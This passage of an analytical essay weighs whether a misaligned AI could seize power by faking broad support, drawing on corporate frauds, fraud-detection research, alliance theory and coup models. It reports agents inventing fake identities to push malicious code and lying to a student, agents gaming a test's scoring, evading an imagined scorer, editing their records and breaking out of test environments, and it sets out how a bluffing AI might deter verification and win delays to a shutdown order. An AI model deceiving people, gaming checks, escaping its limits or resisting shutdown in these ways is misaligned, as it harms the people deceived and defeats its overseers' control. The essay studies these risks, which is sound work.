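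Two laboratory employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, raised concerns within the company, and the laboratory's director resigned. Holmes later threatened all three with lawsuits because she and Balwani thought the three were talking to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou's article appeared in October 2015, five and a half years after the false reports went to Walgreens. Federal inspectors had visited the laboratory a few weeks earlier and found faults that put patients in immediate danger. By then Holmes and Balwani had raised more than $800 million, and investors had at one point valued the company at $9 billion, according to Quartz's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes' fraud conviction is upheld by an appeals court*.

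This fraud was partly self-fulfilling. Holmes's false claims of support from drug companies helped her win a real partnership with Walgreens, which she could then show to investors. But the $800 million did not make the device work, just as American belief in Khrushchev's missiles had not produced them.

### Madoff

Bernard Madoff told clients he was earning them steady returns by trading shares and options, but he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* reports that the fraud lasted about 20 years and that his firm may have made none of its claimed trades for 13 of those years.

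Some professional investors saw that something was wrong. In November 2003 a manager connected with the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies warned colleagues by e-mail about their investment with Madoff. The e-mail, later published as an exhibit by the SEC (2003), mentioned a former Madoff trader who did not really know how the firm made its money. Varma's *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies* quotes another passage that warned of "nasty allegations" and frozen accounts. Renaissance halved its investment and later withdrew the rest, according to Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004*.

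Aksia, a firm that advises investors in hedge funds, asked Madoff for his balance sheet and then hired a private investigator, who watched the auditor's office for three weeks, according to Institutional Investor's *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns*. *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence* reports that the auditor of this multi-billion-dollar business had three employees, one of them a 78-year-old living in Florida. Madoff also held the assets, placed the trades and kept the records himself, so no independent firm could contradict him.

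Many other people relied on intermediaries. Tremont, an investment firm, had placed $3.3 billion of its clients' money with Madoff by the end. According to *Madoff feeders' due diligence attacked as lawsuits mount*, those clients alleged in court that Tremont had promised careful due diligence and had not done it. Such firms typically charged 1 per cent a year plus 10 per cent of profits for finding and checking investments, according to Private Banker International, so they earned more the longer they found nothing wrong with Madoff. The same article reports that Credit Suisse had urged customers to withdraw from Madoff more than eight years earlier, but its clients still lost almost $1 billion.

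The officials did worse than the investors. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and carried out three examinations and two investigations, none of them thorough. In 2001 its New York office received a complaint and decided the next day not to investigate, the SEC Office of Inspector General found. The inspector general thought the worst lapse was that nobody confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party. Investigators did not do so even after questioning Madoff under oath in May 2006, according to Hedgeweek.

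No check exposed Madoff. During the 2008 financial crisis, clients asked for more money than he had, and that December he confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. Whittall's *Madoff fallout* puts the fraud at $65 billion, including the profits Madoff had invented. Three months after the confession, the official in charge of recovering the money had found less than $1 billion.

The sceptics are right that some well-informed people check, but those who then quietly leave avoid a loss without warning anyone else. The SEC learned of Renaissance's doubts only because its examiners happened to come across the e-mails, and Pfizer's low opinion of Theranos in 2009 did not reach Walgreens in 2010.

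### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, lied about something even easier to confirm. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard was not a customer. The company filed for insolvency a week later. The *Financial Times*, which had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, reported that for three years EY had accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee about an earlier account in Singapore instead of asking the bank there.

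The German financial regulator had meanwhile partly sided with Wirecard. In 2019 it banned investors for two months from betting on a fall in the company's shares, and it filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported the suspicions. By then Wirecard was one of Germany's thirty leading listed companies and had at one point been worth more than €20 billion. Such success can change what officials think they are protecting. An AI that had attracted enough money from respectable investors might likewise face a regulator more worried about a panic than about the AI.

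### How long frauds last, and who ends them

Famous frauds, like famous bluffs, are not typical, and they probably last longer than most. For a broader range of cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, asked investigators to describe the largest fraud against an employer that they had examined between January 2024 and September 2025. Its report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), gives a median time to detection of 12 months among 2,402 usable answers. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, and 5 per cent lasted more than five years.

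In the survey, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, and false financial statements lasted 24. These cases are the most like a false claim of strength. The survey covers only frauds that somebody discovered and traced to a culprit, so it leaves out the most successful ones. But most of the people in it were stealing quietly and hoped nobody would check. An AI that tells forty powerful people it is winning gives them a reason to check, so it would probably have less time than the survey suggests.

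*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. After Enron's fraud came out in 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. Suppose that 3 per cent of those clients were then found to have committed fraud, compared with 1 per cent of similar companies under normal scrutiny. If both groups were equally honest beforehand, normal scrutiny was finding at most a third of the frauds.

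A third is their best estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. The true share may be lower, since even close scrutiny misses some frauds. They also estimate that about one in ten large American public companies commits securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because companies usually settle such cases out of court without admitting anything. Even so, the estimates suggest that professional scrutiny does not reliably catch false claims.

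The people who expose a fraud are often not the ones responsible for detecting it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news items on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, and journalists and industry regulators in 13 per cent each. Auditors accounted for 10 per cent, the SEC for 7 per cent and shareholders for only 3 per cent. The researchers argue that employees learn about a fraud in the course of ordinary work, whereas an outside investigator has to look for it. In the ACFE survey, tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

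An AI has no employees to expose it, but the people it falsely names as supporters could do so even more easily. If the AI falsely names the colonel as an ally, he will know the claim is untrue as soon as he hears about it. Every false name therefore adds a person who can refute part of the claim. The AI could leave out the names, but then the fund manager would have less reason to believe it has supporters.

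### Why people skip the checks

The simplest reason people don't check claims is that checking takes time and money. Suppose the fund manager is ready to give the AI $1 million, sees a 5 per cent chance that its claims are false, and would lose all the money if they are. The expected loss is $50,000, so a $10,000 check that reliably detects the lie is worth making. But suppose the AI also offers $50,000 to anyone who joins this week, and the check would take a month. The manager is 95 per cent sure that the offer is real, so waiting seems to cost another $47,500. This raises the apparent cost of checking to $57,500, which is more than the expected loss, so the check is no longer worthwhile. An AI that is bluffing can make such an offer at no expense because it does not have to pay the $50,000.

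Earlier recruits make checking look less necessary. If the manager assumes that the deputy minister has checked, and so lowers the estimated chance of a lie to half a per cent, the expected loss falls to $5,000 and the $10,000 check isn't worth making even without a deadline. Later recruits can skip the check for the same reason, as in an information cascade. Something like this happened when Holmes claimed that Johns Hopkins University had evaluated her device. According to the US government, the university had relied on information from Theranos and never validated the machine.

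Secrecy gives a bluffer an excuse for refusing an inspection. Madoff said little about his methods and often cancelled meetings, saying he was ill. An AI that claimed to be protecting secret allies would have a better excuse, and if a supposed ally denied involvement, it could say the ally was keeping the secret. Telephoning two supposed allies at random would therefore be much less decisive than a similar check in ordinary business.

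Victims and employees also have reasons to keep quiet. In the ACFE survey, 46 per cent of the organisations did not refer their case to the police, and 35 per cent of those gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could identify as whistleblowers, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. An official who reported the AI after delaying a shutdown order for it would be admitting to a possible crime as well as to having believed a forgery.

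### When the risk is prison instead of money

An investor who misjudged Theranos lost money, but someone who backs a rogue AI could go to prison, or die if the struggle turned violent. That should make people more careful. If the fund manager dreads prison as much as losing another $20 million, even a half per cent chance that the AI is lying means an expected loss of $105,000, which is enough to justify the $10,000 check despite the deadline. Most people would not consider joining at all, so they could refuse without checking anything.

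The same danger makes some checks harder. Walgreens could have called Pfizer without risk. A fund manager who calls the deputy minister to ask about secret dealings with an AI may be talking to someone who will report the call, or to a real conspirator who now sees the manager as a threat. The manager also can't easily hire accountants to investigate. Officers approached by coup plotters face a similar problem, because asking a colleague about the plot can look like joining it. A person who only wants to stop the AI is safer, because they can take the letter to the police.

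People are also more careful when they think they are risking more, and an AI can ask for favours that look small. Sending it $1 million is plainly dangerous, but a deputy minister who asks for one more legal opinion before signing a shutdown order risks very little and could later defend the delay as ordinary caution. People may therefore guard money more carefully than they guard procedures.

Pfizer, Renaissance and Aksia are evidence that competent people can see through false claims, but Holmes and Madoff still raised enormous sums after those firms had refused or left. A bluffer has to fool only some of the people who control resources. How much this helps an AI depends on whether it can replace the people who refuse. An AI seeking money can try thousands of fund managers, but only a few officials may be able to delay a particular shutdown order. If all of them check the AI's claim by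 ringing the right number, it has nobody else to ask.

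## What AI systems have so far managed

Elizabeth Holmes forged three reports and relied on nobody calling Pfizer to check. An AI attempting the bluff would have to go further and invent supporters who seem independent of one another, answer questions as each of them, and persuade strangers to act. By late 2026, AI systems had done versions of all these things, though mostly in tests and for other purposes.

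### Crowds that do not exist

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how software could fake a crowd. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses in real time. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Platforms could catch older networks of fake accounts because the accounts behaved alike, but each account in a swarm could have its own face, slang and posting hours.

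Such a swarm could produce synthetic consensus, a false appearance of broad agreement. The agents would spread one idea through communities that rarely interact, phrase it to suit each one, and like the resulting posts. Readers would think that many unconnected people had reached the same view.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that each person's opinion is right two times in three. If five independent people say the claim is true, the reader should be about 97 per cent sure. If all five only repeat what one informed person thinks, the reader should be about 67 per cent sure. If one AI with no knowledge of the matter runs five accounts that all say the claim is true, their agreement is no evidence, and the reader should stay at 50 per cent.

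Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they foresee "conditional claims", which depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated messages from unclear sources. The activity they report so far is more modest. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of little-visited websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

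Schroeder and colleagues' main example from before generative AI, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, is discouraging for a bluffer. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators, but writing posts faster would not by itself get them to more users.

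People who come to expect fake accounts may also put more trust in verified accounts and people who were already famous. That would make a crowd of fake accounts less useful to an AI and a single real official more useful.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They use Mali and Ethiopia to examine what such swarms could do in countries with armed conflict and little trust in institutions, and present this as a near-future risk. They expect teams of humans and AI to come first, with the humans supplying local knowledge, credibility and judgement. They regard swarms that revise their own goals as still speculative, though these are closer to what a misaligned AI might run.

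The same paper explains why a small audience might be enough. Only about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so an online campaign would not reach most people there directly. But internet users include many of the journalists, civil servants and politicians who shape national debate, and they may mistake what they see online for public opinion. Their beliefs would matter more to a bluffing AI than those of the wider public.

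Real people can also post messages that an AI writes for them. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this cyborg propaganda. An organiser issues an instruction, an AI rewrites it in each supporter's style, and the supporters post the results under their own names. Leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content, and they link it to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes comments for its users to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

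Humans run these operations, although Kunst and colleagues say that the organisers can switch on an "autopilot" mode in which the AI also drafts the instructions. Their paper develops a concept and does not measure how well the method works. The method would suit a bluffer because a telephone call to one of the posters would not expose it. The caller would reach a real person who did post the message and may well agree with it. The audience is wrong only in thinking that the posters spoke up independently.

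### Two accounts against a student

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge on several of them. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried, without being asked, to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press for approval as if other people supported the change.

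Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* describes the incident from the student's perspective. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve his chances of an internship when he noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent used two accounts to reply with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes one of the agent's messages: "I don't think your warning is fair." Demir assumed he was arguing with a human hacker, because the other party was plainly lying.

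Demir did not back down, and the maintainer refused the code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

This was phantom support, though it came from only two accounts. Two can be enough to start an information cascade, but Demir had more than a private hint to go on, because anyone with the skill could read the code and see what it did. An official who hears that thirty colleagues have joined an AI can only ask them whether it's true. A maintainer also risks very little by rejecting a stranger's code, whereas an official might fear what a victorious AI would do to those who had refused it.

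AISI's test conditions made the behaviour more likely. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits, but agents went beyond them in some runs without that mistake. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

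According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic's own assessment in October called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The agent lied to complete an ordinary challenge its testers had set, so the case is good evidence that a current system will invent people when they seem useful, but weak evidence that it would do so to gain power for itself.

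### Hundreds of agents on one project

Two accounts fall far short of forty allies with consistent stories, but a much larger incident at OpenAI earlier the same month gives some idea of how many agents can work together. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them had impossible tasks by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

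The agents divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own results. Some of these agents did so and crashed.

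Over 90 per cent of 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that at least one agent refused after judging the activity malicious.

The rush to join is a poor guide to how people would behave, although it resembles a movement passing its tipping point. Most of the agents had the same aim, to trick the scoring, and a single internal OpenAI model did most of the work. A colonel and a fund manager have different aims from the AI and from each other. Both could also go to prison, while an agent with an impossible task had little to lose. The agents on the board also did not have to bluff about their numbers, because newcomers could see the messages and use the tools that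 others had made.

The incident is better evidence that an AI could run many invented allies at once. Agents that can share findings, assign work and track who is doing what could probably also keep forty sets of forged letters consistent. However, METR describes duplicated effort and some conflicts among the agents in the incident.

The agents also concluded from a research paper about the test that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days on ways to fool it. Hundreds of agents can evidently build on one wrong assumption, much as people do in a cascade. A bluffing AI made up of many copies might be just as wrong about what a deputy minister fears or whom a colonel trusts.

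Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the three investigators, says the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Their tampering with records targeted the automated scorer. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to review the material. They are therefore more likely to have missed some deception than the attack's general shape.

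### A pound for charity

The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes.

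The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

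The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. This suggests that a bluffing AI would not need good evidence to sound convincing. But participants had little to lose by being wrong about a policy, whereas a fund manager with a million dollars at stake has a reason to call someone and check. The AI's lead over humans was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0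 among those who knew less).

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded a few more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

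Giving twenty-one pence to a well-known charity is very different from supporting a rogue AI. The money was a bonus participants had just received, the cause was respectable, and nobody had to break the law, deceive an employer or come back the next day. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people in conversation to do something small and safe, but it did not measure how quickly that ability falls as the act becomes more dangerous.

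The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading might not matter if a bluffing AI needs only one signature approving a delay, but an AI that needs a fund manager to keep paying for its servers would have to keep persuading him or give him some other reason to continue.

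An AI would also have to get people to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get fifteen minutes of someone's attention outside a paid study, and that platforms increasingly check who is contacting whom. A deputy minister's office may delete the message unread. The study's participants were also deciding what they thought of a policy or a charity, so the results provide little evidence about whether an AI could convince anyone that it was going to win.

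### People who work for an AI

Some people already take instructions from AI systems, or at least believe they do. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. Heise online's *Rent a human* reports that the site claims more than 500,000 registered workers, but that humans write some of the job requests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 posted jobs and found that 99 had come through channels built for software. Those 99 do not show that an AI initiated the work, since a person may have told it what to post.

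It is unclear how much work anyone has done through the site. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* quotes a worker who disliked the "incessant messages from an AI employer". Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, says that the German newspaper *Die Zeit* found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles, which, if true, would mean that most of the site's workforce did not exist.

An AI could pay people to do things software cannot, such as standing in a public square or attending a meeting as its representative. Taking the job would not mean they had joined its side, and they might not know who they were working for.

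In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on X. Later that year it promoted a cryptocurrency that a stranger had created as a joke, and within weeks buyers had pushed the coin's total value into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a coin is worth something only because people expect others to buy it, so belief created the value. But the buyers were speculating on a coin and did not have to obey the chatbot. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, also reviewed its posts and kept control of its money.

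Humans were also behind much of Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents were supposed to post and people were supposed only to watch. Some observers took the posts as a sign that AIs were beginning to organise. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the site's roughly 1.5 million registered agents, and that humans could post while posing as agents. The number of accounts was therefore very little evidence of how many independent AIs there were.

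An AI agent won some sympathy from strangers in February 2026, after it published an attack on a software developer. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's post. Willison (2026) thinks the agent could have acted on its own but notes that its owner could just as easily have directed it. The commenters risked nothing, and they supported the agent because they thought its complaint was fair, not because they expected it to win.

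### The steps still missing

The table sets these results against the steps that the bluff requires.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Invent people who support a false claim | An agent argued with a student through two accounts | A test that reached real people |
| Coordinate many agents | About 1,200 shared a message board and 700 attacked a company | A test that reached a real company |
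| Change strangers' opinions | AI did better than elite debaters | Experiments |
| Get people to give money | AI raised gifts from a £1 bonus by 21 pence | An experiment |
| Hire people for tasks | Software posted jobs, but reports conflict on whether anyone completed them | A real market, with humans often in charge |
| Fake broad public agreement without human direction | No clear evidence at scale | Forecasts |
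| Convince powerful people that an AI is winning | None in these cases | None |
| Win lasting support that puts the supporter at risk | None in these cases | None |

None of these systems attempted the whole bluff, but this is only mildly reassuring because none had an obvious reason to try. Mythos 5 needed a maintainer to accept some code, and the agents at OpenAI were trying to get a better score, so telling anyone that they were about to take power would not have helped. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Given how common such misbehaviour is, the absence of a bluff in the cases above probably has more to do with the agents' goals than with any reluctance to deceive.

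Researchers could test part of the missing step without having an AI try to bluff real officials. They could give volunteers money they might lose, have an AI claim that most of the other volunteers had already joined it, and let the volunteers contact one another. This would measure both whether volunteers believed the AI and whether they would commit to joining it, whereas the debating study measured opinions when participants had nothing to lose.

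## Would people join an AI that seemed to be winning, and stay?

Even if an AI convinced forty powerful people that it was winning, most of them might try to stop it. States face a similar choice when another state becomes very powerful, and scholars of international relations have long argued about it. A state can bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side, or balance, which means uniting with others against it. Premise 3 holds only if enough people bandwagon, and premise 5 only if they stay after learning that the AI faked its strength.

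### How states respond to a rising power

Stephen Walt concluded in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that balancing is "far more common than bandwagoning". He relied largely on a study of alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He also concluded that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. A powerful state seems more threatening if it is nearby, well armed for attack and apparently aggressive.

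Displays of strength can therefore backfire. Japan's leaders expected their alliance with Germany and Italy to deter the United States, but Walt notes that the alliance led the Americans to resist Japan harder and to move closer to Britain and the Soviet Union. An AI that advertised its powerful allies might provoke a similar response.

Walt (1985) argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that joining the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". Joining the weaker side is safer for a state because its partners there cannot easily dominate it later. An official who believed an AI was about to take over would have the same reason to help stop it.

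Schweller (1994) replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that Walt had looked only at states facing a serious external threat, and had defined bandwagoning as giving in to it. This leaves out unthreatened states that join a likely winner for a share of the gains. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France won over nearly all the powers that had opposed him. He promised England £225,000 a year and some territory, and offered subsidies to several German princes. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria and other middle-sized German states at the expense of tiny ones, and Bavaria pledged 20,000 troops in return.

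States may also join the likely winner for safety, even when neither side threatens them more than the other. Schweller gives the example of the Italians in the War of the Spanish Succession, who went over to Austria after its army beat the French at Chiari. A historian he quotes says they "only wanted to be on the winning side". Of these examples, the Italians are the most like the fence-sitters an AI would need.

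Schweller's examples show that bandwagoning for profit happens, but he does not count how often. Walt's survey is more systematic but can't show what unthreatened states do. The leaders in Schweller's examples had real armies and could hand over money or land. None of them attracted allies by inventing an army, so the examples are better evidence that people join winners than that they join bluffers.

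According to Schweller, Walt thinks states are most likely to balance when they are strong enough to affect the result, have allies available and face a war whose outcome is still in doubt. A bluffing AI would want each official to feel weak and alone, and to believe it was too late to resist. Faking support could help with all three, since an official who thinks thirty of forty colleagues have joined the AI would see few potential allies left. But the AI would have to look almost certain to win. If it seemed to have a 60 per cent chance, an official might conclude that it was dangerous and that there was still time to stop it.

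Balancing can also be slow. One of Walt's critics, Robert Kaufman, pointed to how long the Western democracies took to unite against Hitler. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions had been unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. An AI could benefit for years from similar uncertainty about its aims, but it would lose much of that advantage if it announced that it was about to win.

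### Individuals, companies and states facing an AI

Resistance is much easier for the fund manager than it was for the Dutch, because a person who wants to stop an AI can call the police, while a state that wants to balance against a stronger power has to find allies. Many people would probably just delete the message, without joining or resisting.

Looking stronger could lead more people to help the AI, but also more people to report it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a cautious offer of paid work leads 2 per cent of recipients to help and 1 per cent to report it, while a claim of imminent victory leads 10 per cent to help and 5 per cent to report it. If the AI writes to forty people who decide independently, the bolder claim raises the expected number of helpers from 0.8 to 4 and the chance of at least one report from 33 to 87 per cent. The police may take one report for a hoax, but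 one competent investigator might be enough to find the AI's servers, whereas the AI needs several helpers. Looking strong could therefore easily get the AI shut down before it gains useful allies.

A company might host an AI because the AI pays well, much as small states joined Louis XIV for subsidies. Its competitors would then have a commercial reason to expose the arrangement, and its employees might also have reason to expose it if they feared prosecution. A company can also resist on its own. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024) describes internal balancing, in which states respond to a threat by building up their own strength. A data-centre company could do something similar by cutting the AI off from its other systems and deciding in advance who may disconnect the AI.

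A state could give the AI far more than a company could, including protection from foreign police. Schweller expects satisfied states to defend the existing order and dissatisfied ones to join a rising challenger. A government losing a war might offer the AI servers in exchange for help against its enemies. *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (Carter 2022), a statistical study of small states, links bandwagoning to domestic strife and recommends helping unstable states build up their bureaucracies early. But a government that sheltered the AI would probably try to control it, using its own engineers and police. Sheltering the AI could also alarm other states into uniting against both of them.

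### Why would a victorious AI reward its helpers?

A recruit's help may be worthless to the AI once it has won. By then the recruit has also betrayed one employer and knows some of the AI's weaknesses. The AI might therefore be tempted to get rid of the recruit, as human victors sometimes are with their allies. Building on earlier research showing that dictators purge military elites after coups, Goldring and Matthews (2024) argue in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* that the choice of victims depends on how much each purge would help or harm the dictator. The deputy minister might therefore expect the AI's goodwill to last only as long as the AI needed ministers.

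According to Wikisum's *Walt*, a summary of Walt's 1987 book, Walt thinks a dominant partner has to make sacrifices to show that it will not turn on those who join it. States that ally against a threat need less reassurance because they already share an interest in defending themselves. A weak AI would struggle to make such sacrifices, for the same reason it cannot easily prove its strength.

People who debate AI takeover online disagree about how serious this problem is. Some argue that humans can make credible offers through courts and contracts they intend to uphold, while an AI that is openly breaking the law and lying to take power cannot. They compare the AI to revolutionaries who turn on one another after destroying the rule of law. One reply is that humans also coordinate badly and break promises, so someone oppressed by the existing order might side with an AI for a decent chance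 of getting something in return. Another is that the AI could arrange for its helpers to keep some bargaining power after it won. None of these opinions is based on an observed case.

A doubtful promise might be enough to get a small favour. Suppose the AI promises the deputy minister $100 million after it wins. The minister gives it a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 2 per cent chance of paying if it does, so the promise is worth $1 million on average. The minister dreads prison as much as losing $20 million. Joining the AI openly would carry a 50 per cent chance of prison, equivalent to an expected loss of $10 million, so the promise is far too small. But if asking for one more legal opinion carries only a 1 per cent chance of prison, the expected loss is $200,000, which is less than the promise is worth.

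The AI can't necessarily buy larger favours by promising more, since a liar can promise $10 billion as easily as $100 million. The minister should therefore think the larger promise is less likely to be honest. Paying in advance avoids this problem, but a weak AI has little to pay with.

Joining out of fear of being on the losing side requires less trust, because the minister may only hope that the AI will leave its helpers alone. But the minister must still expect the AI to treat them better than everyone else. In the earlier example, a threat to make staying out worth −2 raised the gain from joining, b, from 1 to 4. If the minister thinks the AI will treat its helpers just as badly, joining is also worth −2 and b falls to zero. People who expect an AI to kill everyone therefore have no selfish reason to help it.

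Some recruits might not need to rely on the AI's promises. One argument in the online debate is that a misaligned AI would divide people by offering ambitious ones more power, as the conquistadors did by exploiting local quarrels. For example, a colonel who became president with an AI's help would command an army, so the AI couldn't easily withhold the reward. But the colonel may still depend on its advice, and could later lose power without noticing when it happened.

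A bluff about the AI's strength would add little to its support from people who share its goals or have become attached to it. They might hand it dangerous powers even after learning what it intended to do.

### Capozza's model of who matters

The argument so far has mostly counted recruits as if each mattered equally. In Capozza's 2026 model, a coup is a coordination problem among members of an elite, whose influence comes, roughly, from controlling weapons, giving orders that others obey, or being close to where the struggle will be decided. People with none of these add nothing, so "a mass mob is not a small coup." A captain with fifty soldiers outside the president's office might matter more than ten thousand demonstrators in another city.

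Capozza also explains why an elite fence-sitter might join early. The winners of a coup purge the losers, so an officer who waits too long to join may be purged. In the model, fence-sitters therefore act before the outcome is clear, whereas in an ordinary collective effort they could let others take the risk and still enjoy the result. This helps a bluffing AI, because people hurrying to avoid a purge have little time to check its claims.

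It is less certain how strong this pressure would be on the AI's targets. According to *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua purged their rivals from the security forces but exiled some civilian opponents and won others over. A fund manager targeted by the AI might reasonably hope to be treated like those civilians, and wait before taking a side.

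Plotters wait until the risk of hanging is worth taking. If they gain b by succeeding and lose k by failing, and their chance of success is P, an attempt is worth Pb − (1 − P)k, a formula Baker and colleagues also use. Plotters therefore act once P reaches k/(b + k), which is one half if they fear hanging exactly as much as they want power. In Capozza's view, the actual success rate of about one half reflects what plotters stand to gain and lose, not how strong their governments were.

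On this reading, the elite officers, who succeeded in 76 per cent of their attempts, behaved as if they would lose about three times as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding. The officers outside the elite, who succeeded in 29 per cent, behaved as if they would lose less than half as much as they would gain. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next week has even less to lose. If failure leaves it no worse off, any chance of success justifies an attempt. Such AIs might bluff often, even at very poor odds, but the officials they approached would still have careers and freedom to lose.

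The historical trend fits Capozza's account. Baker and colleagues report that coup attempts have become rarer while their success rate has stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if plotters always waited for the same odds. But the same pattern could also occur if fewer people wanted a coup and governments were as strong as before.

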